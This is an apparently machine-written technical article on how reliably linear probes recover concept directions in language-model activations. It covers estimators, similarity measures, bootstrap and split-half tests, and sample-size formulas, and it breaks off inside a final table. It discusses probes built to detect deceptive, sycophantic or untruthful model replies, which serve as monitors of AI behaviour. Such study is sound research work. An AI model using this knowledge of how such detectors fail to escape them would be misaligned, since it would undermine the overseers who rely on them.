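# Stability of linear probe directions under few-shot training, bootstrap resampling and input noise

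## What a probe direction is and why it can be poorly determined

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether the network encodes some property of its input, such as whether a statement is true or a reply is deceptive. The trained probe has one weight for each activation coordinate plus a constant, and the weights define a direction in activation space. Many researchers interpret that direction as the way the network represents the property. They are assuming that training on fewer examples, or on other examples of the same kind, would produce much the same direction. This assumption has to be tested empirically, and high accuracy is not enough to confirm it.

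A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of d numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and d = 2,048. To get a single vector per layer for a whole text, called its activation, researchers either take the vector at the last token or average over tokens.

Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to the features of each layer of an image-recognition network without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, which showed that the classes became easier to separate with depth. That comparison needed only the probes' accuracy, but more recent work also uses the direction defined by a probe's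 weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) adds the direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces which internal computations contribute to the direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains one probe for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, and studies the angles between the six directions. If those directions depend largely on which examples happened to be in the training sample, the angles do too.

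### Contrast sets

Training a probe requires labelled activations, which usually come from a contrast set: texts that show the property (the positive class) and texts that lack it (the negative class). In a matched-pair set, each positive text has a negative twin that differs as little as possible in other respects. Bajwa and Poesio's deception set takes 306 true facts, removes the last five words of each, and places the remaining fragment once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe uses only the activations on the fragment, so the wording is identical within each pair and only the context differs. In their sycophancy set, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. The pairs in their high-stakes set are matched more loosely, since they share a situation but not the same wording.

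Contrast sets vary widely in size. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses 30 paired sentences in French and English, and Palit and colleagues use 5,000 examples per class. Reblitz-Richardson trains each moral probe on 32 pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic, for 64 examples in total. The contrast set is part of the measurement, and Belinkov (2021) makes this explicit in *Probing Classifiers* by writing a probe's performance as a function of the dataset, the classifier and the model.

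### Two ways to compute a direction

The simpler estimator is the mean-difference direction,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the positive class and μ⁻ that of the negative class. To classify a new activation, one projects it onto θ and compares the result with a threshold, for which Palit and colleagues take the midpoint between the two classes' average scores. On matched pairs θ equals the average of the within-pair differences, so whatever the twins share cancels, as Bajwa and Poesio point out. The computation involves no optimisation and costs very little: *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applies it to six datasets at each of 80 layers, which gives 480 directions.

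Logistic regression starts instead from the classification task. Give each training activation xᵢ a label yᵢ, +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative, and let its score be w·xᵢ + b. The fit looks for the weight vector w and the bias b that minimise

L(w, b) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))).

Each term is small when the score has the correct sign and a large magnitude. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, and changing b shifts the boundary without rotating it. Dividing w by its length gives the probe direction, w/‖w‖.

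*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the mean difference depends only on the class centroids, while the logistic weight vector is fitted to every training activation and can therefore separate the classes better when their means do not distinguish them well. Researchers also use penalised logistic regression and the activation pattern, which is the weight vector multiplied by the covariance of the activations. These differ in stability too.

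### Why few examples leave the direction open

If three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones however the points are coloured. This can fail with four points. For example, no line separates the colours when two opposite corners of a square are red and the other two are blue. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided the points are in general position, which here means that no point lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others.

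A count of equations shows why. Ask the probe to give every training example a score of exactly yᵢ:

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, N.

These are N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. If the points are in general position and N is at most d + 1, the equations have a solution for every choice of labels. For Reblitz-Richardson's probes, there are 64 equations in 2,049 unknowns, which leaves 1,985 dimensions of freedom. One can add to a solution w any vector perpendicular to all the differences between training activations, then adjust b so that every training score stays the same. This changes the probe's direction, and a long enough vector can turn it nearly as far as one likes. All these probes classify the training set perfectly, and the same would be possible with random labels.

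With random labels, the problem persists well past d + 1 examples. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates a result by Thomas Cover. If labels are assigned by fair coin tosses and the points satisfy certain conditions, a hyperplane almost surely separates a large dataset as long as the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of examples. For d = 2,048, the limit is about 4,096 examples. Candès and Sur prove that, for normally distributed data, the limit is higher when the labels depend on the activations.

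When the training examples are separable, the logistic regression loss has no minimum. Once some w and b classify every example correctly, each doubling of both lowers every term of the loss. Statisticians say that the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist in this case, meaning that at least one of its components is infinite (*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, 2023). The weights that the software returns then depend on where training stops or on a penalty that the researcher has added. Reblitz-Richardson trains for 50 passes over the data with Adam, a standard optimiser, and the companion paper *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) specifies no weight decay and no early stopping for the same kind of probe. Such a recipe has no explicit rule for choosing among separating vectors, so the result depends on the starting weights and the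 path of the optimiser.

Reblitz-Richardson reports an artefact that shows this matters in practice. One analysis tracked the average cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between directions) among the six moral probes across 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2's training. A first run, which had no fixed random seed and was resumed in batches, produced values that clustered spuriously around 0.38 and 0.28. Fixing the seed removed the two clusters and left the accuracy curve unchanged. The randomness of probe training had therefore visibly affected the directions but not the accuracies. Fixing the seed makes the average similarity repeatable, but it does not make the chosen vector any more correct.

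The mean difference does not have this problem, because it is unique for a given dataset. But each class average has sampling error in all d coordinates, so a new sample of 64 texts would give a different θ. Having few examples in many dimensions hurts both estimators, and logistic regression has the further problem that even a fixed dataset does not determine a unique direction.

### Three questions that accuracy runs together

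It is tempting to say of an accurate probe that it has "found the direction" for a concept. The phrase bundles three claims.

Held-out accuracy, unlike training accuracy, can show whether a probe classifies new examples. Alain and Bengio warned that probes with enough features to fit random labels would give meaningless measurements. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50 on held-out examples, exactly chance, whereas probes trained on the true labels reached a median of at least 0.998 on trained checkpoints. Small test sets give weaker evidence. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a perfect 16 out of 16 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true accuracy of about 0.79.

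It is a separate claim that a probe direction is reproducible, meaning that a second fit on other examples of the same kind returns nearly the same vector. Reblitz-Richardson notes that with 64 examples and 2,049 parameters, accuracy may be robust while the direction is noisy. This can happen because any hyperplane that passes between the two classes classifies them correctly, and a wide gap leaves room for many such hyperplanes at quite different angles.

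A probe direction may also represent something other than the intended concept. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) report that for simple statements that a city is in a certain country, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. When "not" is inserted into the statements, the correlation becomes −0.63. A probe trained only on the plain statements could therefore learn a direction for probable text. It would classify new city statements well and might change little when refit, but it would fail on the negations. Bajwa and Poesio guard against a similar confusion in their sycophancy set, where 29 per cent of the negative examples are replies that agree with a user who is right, which a probe that detects only agreement would misclassify.

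A direction that tracks only the concept may still have no effect on what the model does. Belinkov observes that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a probe's success shows that activations correlate with a property but does not show whether the model uses the information. Reproducibility is necessary for calling a fitted vector the concept's direction, because otherwise there is no reason to prefer one refit over another, but it is far from sufficient.

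### What each test varies

The three stability tests disturb different parts of the procedure.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | New fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples | The number of training examples | The source of the examples, the estimator, the test set | Yes |
| Bootstrap resampling | Which collected examples enter the fit, and how often each appears | The collected examples, the size of each resample, the estimator | Yes |
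| Noise on test activations | The noise level | The probe and its direction, the test examples and their labels | No |

For the bootstrap, Reblitz-Richardson draws 32 pairs with replacement from the 32 training pairs, retrains the probe, and repeats this 200 times. Bootstrapping and training on fewer pairs can both show how much a direction depends on the particular training examples, but they cannot reveal a flaw shared by the whole contrast set, because every subset and resample contains it.

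In the noise test, by contrast, Reblitz-Richardson trains the probe on clean activations, freezes it, and adds increasing random noise to the test activations until accuracy drops. Because the direction stays fixed, the result depends on how far the test examples lie from the decision boundary relative to the size of the noise. Adding noise to the training activations would be a different test, since the refitted direction could change. Noise added to the model's input would first have to pass through the layers below the probe.

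### The running example

The results of such tests are easier to work out when the true direction is known. Let d = 2,048, and let each activation be its class mean plus independent normal noise with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. The two class means are 8 apart, so the signal S, the squared length of the true difference between them, is 64. The training set has n independent, unpaired examples from each class, and n = 32 makes it the same size as Reblitz-Richardson's.

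Because the noise is the same in every direction, we can rotate the axes so that the means are at +4 and −4 on the first coordinate and equal on the other 2,047. With unlimited data, the mean difference and the logistic weight vector would both point along the first axis, so any component of either vector off that axis is estimation error.

Real activations have unequal variances and correlated coordinates. Marks and Tegmark correct for this with the inverse covariance matrix when they classify data from the same source as the training set. In the running example that matrix is the identity, so the correction has no effect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement between truth probes to high-dimensional noise that dominates a plain comparison of angles. The example avoids this complication by assuming equal variances. It can show how a mechanism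 works, but its numbers do not predict the results for a given model, layer and contrast set.

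## Measuring how far two directions agree

Suppose two research groups, in the setting of the running example, each collect their own 32 positive and 32 negative texts and compute a mean-difference direction. The two directions will differ because of sampling error. To judge how much they differ, the groups need a measure of similarity, and they need to know what values it takes for unrelated directions and for two independent estimates of the same direction.

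### Cosine similarity and its random baseline

The standard measure is the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) notes that most pairs of random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) derives that the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one in d dimensions is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 2,048 the standard deviation is 0.022, so about 95 per cent of random cosines fall between −0.043 and 0.043.

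The two groups will do much better than that. Each estimate is the true difference between the class means, with squared length S = 64, plus an error. In each coordinate a class average has error variance 1/32, so the difference of two averages has 2/32, and over 2,048 coordinates the expected squared length of the error is T = 128. The two groups' errors are independent, so on average they contribute nothing to the dot product, which leaves S. Each estimate's squared length averages S + T. Hence

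expected cosine ≈ S / (S + T) = 64/192 ≈ 0.33.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, writes the same formula in terms of sample size, class separation and dimension, and finds that it matches simulated values to within 0.0015.

A cosine of 0.33 is 15 standard deviations above the random baseline, but it corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, and two thirds of each estimate's squared length is error. A cosine above the baseline shows that the two estimates have something in common, but not that either is accurate.

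Real contrast sets can have far more signal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with d = 1,536, Varshney found that the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts were 33 to 61 within-class standard deviations apart, depending on the layer, compared with 8 in the running example. With 32 prompts per class, the formula would give two independent estimates a cosine of 0.92 to 0.98. The prompts came from two separate datasets and probably differ in more than harmfulness, which would increase the distance between the averages.

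The random baseline does not apply when the two estimates share data. Suppose the labels carry no information, and two mean-difference directions come from equally large training sets that share half their examples. The shared examples contribute the same errors to both directions, so the expected cosine is 0.5, more than 22 standard deviations above the random baseline.

Even for independent estimates, 1/√d can understate the spread of chance cosines, because it assumes that errors are equally large in every direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its activations, which have 8,192 dimensions. If errors were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with the 0.011 that 1/√d gives for d = 8,192.

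The cosine between two directions also depends on how each coordinate is scaled, so a reported cosine means little unless the reader knows the scaling. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that raw cosines between two models' safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across folds of the same data, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them. Its main comparison therefore first divides each coordinate of both models' activations by that coordinate's standard deviation in one of the models.

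### Weighting by the covariance

The ordinary cosine counts a disagreement in a coordinate where activations barely vary as heavily as one where they vary a lot. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on which one wants to compare the probes.

The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the Pearson correlation between their scores. Probes with weight vectors u and v give an activation x the scores u·x + b and v·x + c. Over a dataset with covariance Σ, these scores have covariance uᵀΣv and variances uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv, which the constants b and c do not affect. One can therefore compute the cosine without forming Σ, by scoring the same examples with both probes and correlating the results. Rescaling the coordinates does not change the cosine if one rescales the weights to match, because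 the scores stay the same. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) correlates scores in this way to compare classifier directions from two different models, but it takes the absolute value, which does not distinguish agreement from reversal.

In the running example, Σ reflects both the scatter within each class and the gap between the classes. For classes of equal size, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus ¼δδᵀ, where δ is the true difference between the class means. The second term adds 64/4 = 16 to the variance along the first axis, so Σ has 17 there and 1 on every other axis. Weighting the dot product gives 17 × 64 = 1,088. Each estimate's weighted squared length is about 1,088 + 128 = 1,216, since nearly all of the error lies off the first axis. The two groups' directions thus have a Mahalanobis cosine of about

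1,088 / 1,216 ≈ 0.89,

although their ordinary cosine is still 0.33.

Most of this agreement comes from the gap between the classes. Among positive examples alone, where the covariance is the identity matrix, the two probes' scores correlate at only 0.33. For example, the groups would agree about which texts are deceptive but disagree considerably about which of those are most deceptive.

The covariance should come from examples that neither probe was trained on. If two logistic probes give every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1, their scores correlate perfectly on those examples, even if their directions differ.

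Measures with similar names can also use opposite weightings. The "whitened cosine" in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹, as Mahalanobis distance does, whereas the Mahalanobis cosine uses Σ. Inverse weighting suits vectors that describe displacements of activations, while weighting by Σ suits vectors that score activations. If p = Σu and q = Σv are the activation patterns of two probes with weight vectors u and v, then pᵀΣ⁻¹q = uᵀΣv, so the inverse-weighted cosine of the patterns equals the Mahalanobis cosine of the weight vectors.

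### Predicting whether a probe transfers

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used the weighted measure to explain why some truth probes work in new domains and others fail. It trained logistic regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on ten datasets. Five contain true and false claims that are definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical, respectively. The others cover sycophantic lying, lying where the user expects falsehoods, and three earlier tests of deception. It tested each probe on the other datasets and recorded the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

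Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between the transferred probe and a probe trained on the target dataset predicted AUROC with R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Most ordinary cosines were near zero, which would suggest unrelated directions. This included the cosine between definitional and empirical truth, where the probe transferred with an AUROC of 0.99.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the comparison on more models and concepts. They trained the reference probe and estimated the covariance on one half of the target data, and measured AUROC on the other half.

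| Model and concept | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The correlations between coordinates are essential. When Ying and colleagues discarded them and kept only the variance of each coordinate, R² for the general benchmarks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

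They also derived the relationship mathematically. Let Σ_w be the average within-class covariance in the target domain. For a probe direction w, the quantity

s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_w w)

is the gap between the classes' average scores, in units of the within-class standard deviation. Its largest possible value is z = √(δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ), and the direction Σ_w⁻¹δ, known as Fisher's discriminant, attains it. With equally large classes, the Mahalanobis cosine between w and Fisher's direction is

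cos_Σ = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

If the scores within each class are also normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine both rise with s and flatten at the extremes. Their curvatures largely cancel, so a plot of AUROC against the cosine is close to a straight line, with a slope of about 0.56 in the middle when z is large.

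For large z the formula approaches s/√(4 + s²), which is the correlation between the probe's scores and the class labels. This helps explain the high R². If a reference probe separates the target classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels, so similarity to it is nearly a measure of how well w classifies. For the same reason, the method cannot forecast transfer to a domain without labelled examples from it, a limitation that Ying and colleagues acknowledge.

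How well a straight line fits depends on the assumptions. On the main truthfulness data, R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a mean-difference direction, and to 0.83 when Σ contained only the within-class covariance. In simulations, R² fell to 0.84 with strongly unbalanced classes. It fell to 0.67 with tasks whose z was between 0.1 and 2, because each task then had its own slope. Every real task had an estimated z above 20, but those estimates are probably too high because the samples contained fewer examples than the activations have dimensions.

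### Detection, steering and geometry

The Mahalanobis cosine is the relevant measure of stability for a probe that will serve as a detector. If a refitted probe gives almost the same scores on the activations it will be used on, a change in its direction along dimensions where those activations barely vary has no practical effect. This holds only for the distribution used to estimate Σ, because two probes that agree on that distribution can give different scores on inputs whose activations vary along other directions.

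Steering differs from detection because it adds the whole vector to the model's activations. At n = 32 in the running example, each estimate has an ordinary cosine of 0.58 with the true direction. A step of length one along the estimate therefore moves an activation 0.58 along the true direction and 0.82 at right angles to it. The sideways part hardly affects the detector, but all of it passes to later layers. Some sideways movements may have little effect there and others a large one, so the ordinary cosine is only a rough guide to how much damage the sideways part does.

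*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives an example of good detection without useful steering. In one experiment, a single direction classified statements from every domain with an accuracy of at least 0.85. The steering test used general and domain-specific directions extracted by the same procedure from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each direction was added to the model's activations, and the test measured the difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the domain-specific directions may have had an advantage because the training data for many of them resembles the factual questions.

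Researchers also use the ordinary cosine to measure the angle between two concepts, and sampling error biases that angle towards 90 degrees. Suppose the true directions for care and loyalty had a cosine of 0.6. If researchers estimated each direction from its own 32 examples per class, with the signal and noise of the running example, the expected cosine would be 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2. The two directions could then look nearly unrelated because they were poorly measured.

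The same caution applies to comparisons between estimators. In the running example, any angle between the mean difference and the logistic direction is estimation error. Bajwa and Poesio compare five ways of fitting a probe and interpret cosines well below 1 as "genuinely different directions", but estimation error could also produce such cosines. To show that two estimators have different targets, one would need to check that the angle persists as the training set grows.

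### Concepts that need several directions

Some properties need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for instance, might lie around a circle, which takes two. A refit could then return a different pair of axes for the same plane, and comparing the axes one by one would wrongly suggest instability. Principal angles avoid this problem because they compare the planes and don't depend on which axes describe them.

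If the columns of V and W are orthonormal bases of two r-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the r principal angles between the subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses this angle to compare the subspaces in which image-recognition networks encode two quantities. The smallest angle is a lenient test of stability because it is zero for two planes that share a line, even if they are otherwise perpendicular.

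An average over all the angles is stricter. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use one in Neural FOXP2, a method for making Hindi or Spanish a model's default language. For each layer of Llama-3 8B, they subtract the features of English prompts from those of prompts with the same meaning in the target language, and take the main directions of these differences as a steering subspace. They then resample the prompts, recompute the subspace and compare every two resamples b and b′ by

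tr(P_b P_b′) / r,

where P_b = V_b V_bᵀ projects onto the subspace from resample b. The trace equals the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, so the score is their average, and Saha and colleagues take the median over pairs. The planes that share one line would score 0.5.

They report a bootstrap stability of 0.91 for the full method, 0.41 for edits outside the chosen layers and 0.22 for random features. The 0.91 is partly due to selection, because the method chooses layers for high stability as well as strength. The table also lists 0.18 for prompting the model to answer in the target language. Prompting involves no fitted subspace, so it is unclear whether every entry is the score defined above.

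These values are not comparable with ordinary cosines because the cosines are squared, so a cosine of 0.33 becomes 0.11. The chance level also differs. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space have an expected score of r/m, which is 0.002 for r = 4 and m = 2,048, but 0.1 if the analysis first narrows the space to 40 features, as a method that edits only selected features might. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) compares subspaces with chance in its test of reproducibility. For 9 of 11 subspaces, most of the principal angles between the original and validation runs were smaller than a bound for random directions.

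### What to compare a direction with

A stability test also needs a reference direction. The direction fitted on all the data is the most convenient, but it shares examples with every subset, which inflates their agreement. Even if the labels carry no information, a mean-difference direction from m of n examples per class has an expected cosine of about √(m/n) with the full-data direction. Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they correlate one participant with a group average that includes that participant. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) notes that for pure noise this correlation approaches 1/√n, which matches the formula above with m = 1.

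The table shows how much the choice matters in the running example, giving the expected cosines for a mean-difference direction fitted on 16 examples per class.

| Reference direction | With the example's signal | With no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on 32 examples per class, including the 16 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Fitted on 32 other examples per class | 0.26 | 0 |
| True direction | 0.45 | No true direction exists |

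A value of 0.77 against the full-data reference is only slightly above the 0.71 that pure noise would give. Bootstrap refits also overlap with the full data, so they need their own baseline.

Estimating the two directions from separate data avoids the overlap, but leaves less data for each estimate. Said, Oguntade and colleagues did this for sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026). They used four pairs of messages per topic, each with one pleased and one annoyed message. They split 15 topics into groups of seven and eight, computed a mean-difference direction from each group and averaged the cosine between the two directions over 100 such splits. Keeping each topic in one group matters because pairs about the same topic could otherwise give both directions the same error. With last-token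 activations from four models, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

Split-half cosines also help to interpret a comparison between two different directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine between a direction for missed cases and one for false alarms, and compares it with each direction's split-half cosine. A cosine of 0.7 between the two directions suggests that they differ if their split-half cosines are both 0.95, but could be due to estimation noise alone if those are also 0.7.

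Varshney applies this reasoning to quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. An earlier study had reported a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions before and after quantization, but not the number of prompts used. Without that number, readers can't tell whether two independent estimates from one unchanged model would agree better or worse than that. In his own test, with 89 prompts per class, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions from split halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. He concludes that 4-bit quantization rotated the direction, because 0.9647 is more than two standard deviations below the split-half value. This threshold is conservative and could miss a smaller rotation, because both models processed the same prompts and much of the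 sampling error cancels.

Researchers usually want to know how closely an estimated direction agrees with the true one. They cannot observe this directly, but they can estimate it from split halves. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyses the standard formula from neuroscience. If two halves of a dataset correlate at ρ, the estimated correlation between the full-data average and the noise-free signal is √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)). In the running example, halves of 16 examples per class have an expected cosine of 64/(64 + 256) = 0.2. The formula converts this to √(0.4/1.2) ≈ 0.58, which is the correct value for agreement between the true direction and the one estimated from all 32 examples per class.

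The conversion assumes that the two halves have independent errors of similar size. Said and colleagues use a version of it to estimate the highest agreement to expect between directions from different text sources, but caution that its assumptions may not hold for model activations. The measured cosine exceeded this estimate in all 15 of their comparisons between original texts and the same texts translated into English and back. The texts had the same origin, so the errors in their directions were probably not independent.

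## How the direction settles as training examples are added

In the running example, a mean-difference direction computed from 32 examples per class has a cosine of 0.58 with the true direction. Adding examples raises the cosine at a rate that depends only on the signal S and the sampling error T. Researchers can estimate both from a small sample and use them to forecast how many examples they need.

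### Signal and sampling error

Let δ be the true difference between the class means, so that S = ‖δ‖². The estimated difference is θ = δ + e, where the error e arises because each class average comes from a finite sample. If the n examples in each class are independent and both classes have covariance Σ, each average has covariance Σ/n and their difference has covariance 2Σ/n. The expected squared length of e is the sum of its variances over all coordinates:

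T = 2 tr(Σ)/n,

where the trace tr(Σ) adds up the d coordinate variances. If the classes differ in size or covariance, T = tr(Σ⁺)/n⁺ + tr(Σ⁻)/n⁻.

The cosine between the estimate and the truth is

cos(θ, δ) = (S + δ·e) / (√S √(S + 2δ·e + ‖e‖²)).

When the error spreads over many dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to δ, so δ·e is small compared with the other terms. Its squared length also stays close to the average T. This leaves

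cos(θ, δ) ≈ √(S / (S + T)).

δ and e are the legs of a right triangle with hypotenuse θ, and the tangent of the angle between θ and δ is √(T/S).

Two independent estimates agree less with each other than with the true direction, because both contain error. Their expected cosine with each other is about S/(S + T), the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. Psychologists use the same relation for test scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that in classical test theory, the correlation between a score and the unobserved true score is the square root of the test's reliability.

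In the running example tr(Σ) = 2,048, so T = 4,096/n.

| Examples per class | T | Typical length of θ (true length 8) | Cosine with the truth | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 24.0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 128 | 13.9 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 32 | 9.8 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 320 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1,280 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

To find the sample size for a target cosine c with the truth, one solves the formula for n:

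n = n₀ c²/(1 − c²), with n₀ = 2 tr(Σ)/S.

The constant n₀ is the number of examples per class at which error and signal are equal and the estimate lies 45 degrees from the truth. It is 64 in the running example, so a cosine of 0.9 takes about 273 examples per class, 0.95 takes about 590 and 0.99 about 3,150. The number rises steeply as the cosine nears 1 because the tangent of the angle shrinks as 1/√n, so halving the tangent takes four times as many examples. Doubling the distance between the class means would quadruple S and reduce each of these sample sizes to a quarter.

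The third column of the table explains the finding in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) that the raw differences between positive and negative activations shrank, while steering improved, as the researchers added contrastive examples. The paper attributes the shrinkage to regression to the mean, and the formula also predicts it, since the squared length of θ averages S + T. With eight examples per class, adding the unscaled vector would move activations by 24 units, but only about 8 along the true direction. This may also be why small datasets in that study gave their best results at low steering strengths.

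The error adds a predictable amount to the squared length, so it can be subtracted. The sample variances within each class can be used to estimate T, and subtracting that estimate from ‖θ‖² gives an estimate of S. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) derives the equivalent correction for an average of n independent unit vectors. If the true average has length A, the squared length R² of the sample average has expectation A² + (1 − A²)/n, so (nR² − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of A².

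In the running example, eight examples per class would give an estimate of 64 for S, with a standard deviation of about 18. That is accurate enough to plan the rest of the data collection, although the direction computed from the same examples is 70 degrees off. The estimate of S can also be negative, which means that the sample contains no detectable signal.

### Why matched pairs need fewer examples

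The formula for T assumes that the positive and negative examples are independent. Twins in a matched-pair set are not, since they share a topic, a setting and much of their wording. If C is the covariance between a positive activation and its twin, the difference within a pair has covariance 2Σ − C − Cᵀ, and averaging over n pairs gives

T = 2 (tr(Σ) − tr(C))/n.

If the twins share three quarters of the variance, so that tr(C) = ¾ tr(Σ), T falls to a quarter of its unpaired value. S stays the same, because pairing does not move the class means. In the running example, 32 such pairs would give a cosine of 0.82 instead of 0.58, and 69 pairs would be enough to reach 0.9, compared with 273 unpaired examples per class.

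The formula for θ is the same with or without pairing, so the gain comes entirely from sampling both texts of each pair. A researcher who draws 32 positive texts from some pairs and 32 negative texts from others does not get this gain.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built this kind of matching into a large synthetic dataset in *From Stories to Features*. For each of 1,036 contrasts, such as pursuing a goal honestly versus exploiting the reward system, a language model wrote a setup and then two twin stories from it, one for each pole, in the same genre and language. The researchers also tried prompts that add a description naming both poles, and point out that this description cancels in the difference because both twins share it. Strictly, only additive effects on the activations cancel. If the shared setup changes how strongly the model represents the contrast, that variation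 stays in the differences and contributes to T.

### When the noise lies in few dimensions

The approximation holds only if ‖e‖² is close to T in every sample. If the noise is normal and equally strong in r dimensions, the standard deviation of ‖e‖² is √(2/r) times its mean. That is 3 per cent for r = 2,048 and 14 per cent for r = 100, so the formula remains useful when activations have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. At r = 10 it is 45 per cent, and the cosine can vary greatly between samples.

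In the extreme case, all the noise lies along one axis perpendicular to δ. With S = 64 and T = 128, the values for 32 examples per class, the formula still gives 0.58, but the cosine with the true direction exceeds 0.72 in half of all samples and is below 0.34 in one sample in twenty. Comparisons between two estimates are even more misleading. If both groups of researchers make an error of +11 along the noisy axis, their directions agree perfectly, although each has a cosine of only 0.59 with the true direction. If the errors are +11 and −11, the cosine between the two directions is −0.31. In this case, a single comparison between two directions is weak evidence about either of them, and repeated draws are needed to estimate the size of the error.

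### Measured convergence

Scherbakov and colleagues report how well independently extracted vectors agree at three sample sizes, so the formula can be checked on real activations. They used language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and averaged activations over each story's tokens after the first 50. If the agreement a equals S/(S + T), then n(1/a − 1) equals n₀ and should be the same at every sample size.

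| Stories per pole | Cosine between independent vectors | Implied n₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 9–13 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 10–13 |
| 500 | 0.994–0.995 | 2.5–3 |

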